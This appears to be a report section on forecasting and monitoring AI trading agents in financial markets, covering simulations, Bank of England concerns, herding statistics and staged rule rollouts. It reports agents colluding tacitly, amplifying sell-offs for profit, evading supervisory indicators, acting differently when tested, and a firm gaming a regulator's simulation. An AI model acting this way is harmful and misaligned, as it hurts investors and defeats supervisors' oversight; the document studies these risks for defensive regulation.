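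Starting from this combination, Qian raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5, and the groups moved no closer to the target, but a bonus of 18 moved everyone. Extrapolating from the small increase alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that bonuses do not work. A small increase that happens to cross the boundary can cause the opposite mistake, making agents look extremely sensitive to the bonus even though further increases would change nothing.

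Qian also lowered the competing reward, and all eight groups moved to the target. He contrasts this with the failed increase in the bonus. In terms of what agents earned, the highest competing reward fell by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4, while the bonus rose by only 0.5, although Qian describes the two changes as equal in size. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that removing a bad incentive works better than adding a good one.

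The agents' similarity helps explain the sharp boundary. They all ran on the same model, had the same goal and could read the payments in their instructions, so they could be expected to switch at about the same point. Sellers with different costs would switch at different points, making their combined response smoother. The finding is therefore most relevant to markets in which many agents share a model and a goal. In such a market, a successful trial of a 1% fee is weak evidence of how agents would respond to a 3% fee.

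In another part of the study, the theory predicted the advantage of better information much more reliably than the outcome for an individual agent. When agents with different information bet against each other, the differences in how fast their wealth could grow closely matched the differences in what they knew. But when two agents with identical information bet over 40 rounds, one sometimes lost everything because of a single unlucky choice.

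### Agents that influence the choice of rule

The forecasts above predict how agents will respond to a given rule. Agents or their owners may also act before the rule is chosen, to influence which rule the forecast favours. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (2026) describes how to do this by releasing a new AI agent that nobody ends up using. The paper studies bargaining, trade and persuasion between parties that delegate to AI agents, where a regulator picks the market design with the best expected outcome.

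In a made-up example, firms A and B can each use any AI agent on the market, and the regulator picks whichever of two designs leaves the smaller gap between the firms' profits.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 60, B earns 45 |
| After the release | A earns 20, B earns 80 | A earns 60, B earns 45 |

At first the regulator chooses design 1. Firm A then releases an agent that would give B a large advantage under design 1 but is useless to both firms under design 2. The regulator simulates the market again, sees a gap of 60 under design 1 and switches to design 2. Neither firm uses the new agent under design 2, but A earns 10 more than before the release and B earns 5 less.

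The regulator's simulation is accurate throughout, so better forecasting would not help. In this example, A can profit from releasing the new agent only because the regulator adapts, yet *The Poisoned Apple Effect* argues for market designs that adapt as new agents appear. If the regulator could commit to design 1, releasing the agent would cut A's profit to 20, so A would keep it private. Banning the agent under design 1 would also remove A's gain from releasing it. A rule-setter should therefore check whether a recently released tool reversed the simulation's recommendation, and who released it.

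### Validating a simulation before using it

The best test of a simulation is a past rule change whose outcome is known. The modeller sets up the agents using only data from before the change, records a forecast and compares it with what happened. It helps to choose cases that had different outcomes. For example, a model of arbitrage bots built on data up to February 2024 should reproduce both their growth to half of the gas used on Base and their much smaller share on Arbitrum. A model that gets only Base right may be predicting growth everywhere.

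LLM agents complicate this test because their training data may include the outcome. An agent asked to trade under Nasdaq's 2001 rules might repeat textbook accounts of one-cent steps. The modeller can remove names and dates, change the numbers, or use rule changes from after the model's training ended. To justify simulating the interactions, the forecast should also beat a simple alternative, such as one based on the direct effect alone.

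Next, the modeller should vary whatever the rule-setter cannot observe: the language model, the wording of prompts, the number of agents and the network between them. Based on Chupilkin's results, the forecast for a switch from bargaining to one-by-one trading is a change of between −46 and +48 percentage points, so even the direction is uncertain. For a switch from posted prices to central matching, the forecast is an increase of 9 to 32 points, which is clear enough to support a decision. These ranges come from four models, which do not cover every agent in a real market, so the true ranges are probably wider.

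Ranges need a penalty for vagueness, or forecasters will make them too wide to fail. A standard measure for ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome misses it

A lower score is better. If trading volume rises by 10%, a forecast of 20% to 60% scores 40 + 100 = 140. BiosGroup's range of 15% to 600% scores 585 + 50 = 635, even though its lower end is closer to the outcome.

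To find thresholds, the modeller should test values of the rule well beyond the one proposed, using smaller steps wherever the outcome jumps. The modeller should also run the simulation many times at each value. If an alternative outcome occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 43% chance that it won't appear in a set of eight, but it will almost always appear at least once in 50. The forecast should state how often each outcome occurred, because the average may not match any of them.

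Even a simulation that passes these tests can miss a strategy nobody included. Rule-setters can limit the damage by introducing the rule in one separate market first and publishing the forecast range in advance. If the result falls outside that range, they should find out what the agents are doing differently before extending the rule.

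## Monitoring AI agents in financial markets

To learn what agents do under a new rule, a rule-setter has to measure their behaviour while the rule is in force. This is urgent in financial markets, because agents that sell together can move prices within minutes. Supervisors worry mainly about LLM agents and agents that learn, but trading firms still use them mostly for low-risk tasks. The evidence therefore comes from simulations, where the software is known but often simpler than the agents supervisors worry about.

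### The Bank of England's concerns

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI agents in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She fears that they will react alike to the same prompt or trigger and so amplify a sell-off. She thinks the danger is greater if the agents' objectives drift from their original goals or from those of public policy.

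Breeden presented her tools as ideas to explore. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that could show which features of an agent's design cause herding. The same work could examine whether agents' objectives can include public policy goals, and whether markets need a circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

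Her evidence is mostly indirect, and she gives no example of AI agents amplifying a real sell-off. An industry review supports her statement that firms use autonomous AI mainly for tasks such as research. She also cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute on models whose goals differ from their makers'.

The speech went further than the Bank's earlier position. In April, Breeden had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. Seers (2026) called the June speech a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. In it, Breeden said that those rules had not been designed for autonomous agents and that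 a human could not realistically approve every action.

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether firms' use of AI models could harm financial stability. *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024) quotes his fear that neural networks could learn the value of amplifying a shock. For example, an agent told only to make a profit might discover that selling heavily into a falling market triggers other traders' automatic sales, after which it can buy the shares back more cheaply.

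In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank found a problem, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators. In his speech *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026, Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

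### How a small correlation becomes a large joint trade

Herding is a matter of correlation, the degree to which agents buy and sell at the same time. Suppose N agents trade amounts that vary equally from day to day, and that any two agents' trades have correlation r. The standard deviation of their average trade is then

individual standard deviation × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

If 1,000 agents trade independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the standard deviation of their average trade is only 0.03 times that of a single agent's trades. If the correlation between any two agents' trades (r) is 0.1, the ratio is 0.32, ten times as high. For agents whose daily trades each have a standard deviation of $10,000, the total has a standard deviation of about $320,000 when they are independent and $3.2 million when r is 0.1.

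Adding more agents barely helps, because as N grows the second term disappears and √r remains. At r = 0.1, the average of a million agents varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 between two agents would be almost impossible to notice, but among 1,000 agents it more than triples the variation in their total.

Agents' trades can be correlated even if the agents don't react to one another, because they may share a model, a news source or a rule for cutting risk. A supervisor needs to measure both this correlation and the coupling strength b, because the correlation affects the size of the agents' first joint trade and b determines how much later reactions amplify it.

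### Joint selling in a model of automated wealth management

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents trade 20 shares whose underlying returns come from American data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them when a client has lost more than 15%. All the agents follow fixed rules, but Kohli set the correlation between their views using measurements of real language models.

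In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. With a provider that large, the correlation between two simulated agents' views is about 0.49, so according to the formula, any large group of agents is equivalent to about two independent investors. Having more providers might make a market-wide sell-off less severe.

Similar views among agents made no measurable difference to market-wide selling, because agents with similar views mostly sell some shares to buy others. This crowds them into the same companies without pulling much money out of the market. Market-wide selling came from the automatic risk rules, which required many agents to reduce their holdings on the same day. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed the index down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Kohli tested how several measures changed this figure.

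| Measure | Change in the price fall caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
| Strong random variation in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| A daily cap on agents' trades once their total is high | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

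The three successful measures had no measurable cost for clients when combined. The cap restricted trading on about 15% of days by itself, but on only 0.7% when combined with slower trades and varied settings.

The best measure depends on the risk rule. Varied settings reduced the fall by 65% when every agent responded to volatility, but only by a statistically insignificant 8% when every agent responded to losses. Spreading trades over five days worked better against the loss rule, reducing the fall by 34%.

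Having more providers limits the damage when one provider's model fails. Kohli gave all the agents using one model a false, pessimistic signal for five days. The index fell by 1.05% when that model served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it served 10%. A supervisor worried about a faulty or hacked model should track providers' market shares, even though these shares are a poor guide to ordinary sell-offs.

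In replays of past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash was 8.6 percentage points deeper, but the low point of the 2008 crisis was 1.5 points shallower because the agents had sold early and begun to buy again. The other investors in Kohli's simulation do not anticipate the agents' trades. In a real market, some would buy what the agents were selling, and others would sell ahead of them.

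### The fragility index

Volatility gave almost no warning in these simulations. The index's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. Kohli therefore proposes a *fragility index* that a supervisor could calculate from the agents' combined trades and public prices:

fragility = Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily trades as a share of normal volume. Y measures how strongly trades move prices. The feedback term κ is the price change that follows a given amount of agent selling, multiplied by the amount that agents sell after a given price change. It has the same role as b in the small model of coupling.

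If Y is 1, volatility is 1.2% a day, q is 4% and κ is 0.2, the index is 1 × 1.2% × 0.2/0.8, or 0.3%. If the agents' combined trades become four times as large, the index doubles to 0.6%.

Kohli calculated the index and several alternative measures from the first half of each of 240 simulated economies, then used each measure to forecast joint selling in the second half. The table shows how much of the variation each measure explained in the 80 economies he set aside for testing.

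| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Variation in agents' combined trades | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation of agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation of agents' trades | 1% |
| Concentration of AI providers | none |

The correlation of trades scores low because it does not reflect how much the agents trade. Agents with r = 0.1 are harmless if they make up a thousandth of trading and dangerous if they make up a third. The low score is consistent with the formula, because the index includes correlation through q, which also depends on how much the agents trade. Correlation is therefore useful for tracking one population over time but poor for comparing populations of different sizes.

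The index is also less precise than its ranking suggests. Its forecasts missed by 0.39 percentage points on average, compared with a typical value of 0.87. All 240 economies used the same kind of relation between trades and prices as the index, which gave it an advantage it might not have in a real market. The feedback term added nothing to the forecasts, because in this model each further sale moves the price less than the one before.

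### Measuring correlation without client data

The agents' trades belong to the clients of competing firms, which cannot simply hand them over. Kohli shows that a supervisor needs only a daily total. Each platform first rescales every client's trades to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds them up. If S is the sum over all N clients, the average of S² is

N + N(N − 1) × r

With 1,000 clients, S² averages 1,000 if they are independent and 100,900 if r = 0.1, so the supervisor can work out r from the totals alone.

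Platforms can even keep their own totals secret. Two platforms can agree on a random number that one adds to its report and the other subtracts, so that each report is meaningless by itself but the sum is correct. The platforms also add random noise to the sum so that nobody can tell whether it includes a particular client. With 100,000 clients and strict privacy settings, this noise changed the estimated number of independent investors by only 0.2%.

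The noise matters more for a tool that has to act every day. With the same settings, the noise triggered the cap on agents' trades on an extra 23% of days. With 10 million clients, it didn't trigger the cap on any extra days.

### Problems that volatility does not reveal

Detecting the collusion Hall fears requires other indicators, because colluding agents may trade less. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning speculators that are given an asset's value. If they all buy heavily, the price quickly rises to that value and their profit disappears. The speculators learned, without communicating, to trade more cautiously and earn more than competing speculators would.

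Dou and colleagues found two ways AI speculators could collude without communicating. When other traders cause little random price movement, a sudden price jump suggests that a rival has bought too much, and the other speculators can punish that rival by trading aggressively. When random movement is large, this threat fails, but the speculators can share a learning error. If an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, they underestimate its value, stop trying it, and never discover that it is usually profitable. In both cases, prices reflect less of what the speculators know. A supervisor would have to look at how quickly prices respond to information, since the speculators exchange no messages.

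Monitoring volatility can flag the wrong agents. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of learning agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One was rewarded for profit at low risk, one got a bonus for trading often, to simulate a manipulator, and one got a bonus for following recent price movements. The trend-followers had short periods of heavy losses more often than the other types, while the manipulators had the fewest such periods but the longest. The agents rewarded for low-risk profit had the most volatile returns, so a uniform limit on volatility would have restricted them first.

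Aldridge and colleagues therefore prefer rules aimed at particular behaviour, such as borrowing limits for small investors who follow trends and fees on high cancellation ratios for manipulators. Their experiment only weakly supports this. Each agent trained alone and could not move prices, so the experiment measured the agent's own losses but not its effect on the market. They also ran each setting only once and judged by eye how long the losses lasted.

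A theoretical argument gives better support for the same conclusion. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) proves, within its model, that limits on volatility, turnover or the frequency of losses cannot distinguish stabilising agents from destabilising ones, but statistics on the order of events can. Suppose one market's daily returns are −1%, +1%, −1%, +1%, −1% and +1%, and another's are −1%, −1%, −1%, +1%, +1% and +1%. Both have the same volatility and three days of losses, but the first never falls more than about 1% and the second falls about 3%, because they differ in whether a fall tends to lead to another fall. The paper also shows that a uniform fee can deter agents from trading with a trend but cannot persuade anyone to trade against it, whereas a payment to market makers can.

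### A monitoring plan for a new rule

Suppose a supervisor wants to make wealth platforms spread large automatic sales over five days. It should first measure a baseline, starting before the plan becomes public, because firms may adjust in advance. The length of the baseline depends on the error of the private estimate. By Kohli's formula, the relative standard error of the number of independent investors is about √(2/T) with T days of data, or 9% after a year of trading days and 32% after a month. Only a very large change would be visible in the first month.

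The baseline should keep calm and turbulent days separate. In Kohli's data, the average correlation between two shares was 0.18 in calm markets and 0.48 in stressed ones, and agents' trades may also become more correlated under stress.

The supervisor then needs indicators of what agents do as well as of what happens to investors:

| Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Correlation of clients' rescaled trades | Agents act together more often |
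| Agents' combined trades as a share of volume | Their joint trades become larger |
| Agents' net sales on the day after a market fall | They react to falls more strongly |
| Amount on offer near the best price | The market can absorb less selling |
| Cost of small and large trades | One group of investors pays for the rule |

The indicators of behaviour matter because a trial may not include a crisis. If days are independent, a 60-day trial has a 45% chance of including a day as bad as the worst 1%, but the agents' response to small falls is visible every week. Platforms could also run their agents on recorded prices from a past crash, although Breeden notes that some AI models behave differently when tested.

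### Staged introduction with a comparison group

The supervisor can begin with a random group of platforms and use the rest for comparison. Because of coupling, the gap between the two groups reflects only the direct effect, but introducing the rule in stages can reveal how strong the coupling is. In the small model with b = 0.8, suppose the rule directly cuts a platform's sales after a market fall by 10 units:

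| Platforms covered | Change at covered platforms | Change at other platforms | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −14 | −4 | −5 |
| 50% | −30 | −20 | −25 |
| 100% | −50 | – | −50 |

The supervisor can estimate b from the platforms without the rule. Their change divided by the average change is 4/5 in the first stage and 20/25 in the second, so b = 0.8 both times. The supervisor could therefore forecast the full effect of 50 when only a tenth of platforms have the rule.

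For this, the supervisor must know that the rule, not a calmer market, caused the drop of 4. Platforms in a country without the rule could serve as a second comparison group, as long as they trade different shares. A single early stage is also not enough, because agents may respond smoothly to the first two stages and then jump to a different pattern in the third. The 2012 message fees would also have needed a comparison by trade size, because they affected small and large investors differently.

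Random groups of platforms are less suitable for measuring market outcomes, because all the platforms trade at the same prices. To measure these outcomes, the supervisor could apply the rule to some shares and not to others. Closely linked securities should be in the same group, because funds link the prices of the shares they hold, as the trading halts of August 2015 showed.

### Conditions for reversal

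Before the first stage, the supervisor should publish the conditions for stopping the rollout. For example, it could pause the expansion if the amount on offer falls by 10% relative to the comparison group for 20 days, and withdraw the rule if the fall reaches 20%. Without such limits, officials who are committed to a rule can keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

Too many conditions for reversing the rule would make it impossible to keep. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. It is safer to let only one or two main indicators trigger a reversal and have the others start an investigation.

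Withdrawing a rule does not always restore the old market. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* models a market in which market makers who have left may not return when the earlier conditions do. This is a reason to withdraw a rule early, before it applies to most platforms. It is also a reason to withdraw it from one group at a time, since a sudden reversal is another rule change to which all agents react at once.

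Firms that dislike the rule could try to trigger its reversal, for instance by withdrawing their offers until the amount on offer falls by 20%. The supervisor can make this harder by excluding any firm whose withdrawal explains most of the drop and checking whether that firm also withdrew from shares outside the trial.

### Agents that adapt to the indicators

An indicator loses value when agents learn to satisfy it without changing the behaviour it is meant to measure. If the supervisor counts sales within the same minute, platforms can spread them over ten minutes and still sell together that day. Kohli's daily total is harder to evade, because the main way to lower it is to sell less on the same day. Platforms could still evade it by moving trades into futures or routing them through a firm that does not report.

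The supervisor can measure over several periods, such as an hour, a day and a week, and choose some of them at random after the event. It can also keep a few indicators secret. The rule itself should stay public, because agents that misunderstand it will respond less predictably. Comparing reported trades with the exchanges' own records would show whether trading has moved elsewhere.

Supervisors should probably receive a live index of agents' selling first and publish it with a delay, because every trading program could otherwise use it to decide when to sell. Germany's fuel price register similarly lets competitors see the same prices as drivers.

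### Stops that make agents act together

A kill switch for AI agents would create a new common trigger. Agents could sell early to avoid being trapped, which is the magnet effect that critics saw in China's circuit breaker. The switch would also stop agents that were buying. Kohli's simulation cannot measure the magnet effect because its agents do not anticipate the cap on their trades.

Giving each agent a different selling threshold does not always limit a fall in price. Suppose agents will sell their shares after a large enough fall, and selling all of them lowers the price by another two percentage points. If every agent sells at 5%, a fall of 4% stops there, while a fall of 5% becomes 7%. If the thresholds are instead spread evenly from 3% to 7%, a fall of 5% still becomes 7%, and a fall of 4% becomes 5% because it triggers a quarter of the sales, which lower the price enough to trigger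 others.

Spreading the thresholds has not removed any sales, and in this example it makes the smaller fall worse. Giving other buyers time to arrive does help. This fits Kohli's result that slowing sales worked better against the loss rule than varying settings, though he points out that agents were already selling at different points because their clients held different portfolios.

A limit on how fast agents may sell is therefore a better first safeguard than a switch that turns them all off. The limit can tighten gradually as more agents sell at once, so they have no single threshold to rush to sell before, and it can leave buying unrestricted. Switching agents off still makes sense when a faulty model sends orders its owners never intended. If that model runs most of the market's agents, the supervisor also needs to know beforehand who will keep buying while they are off.
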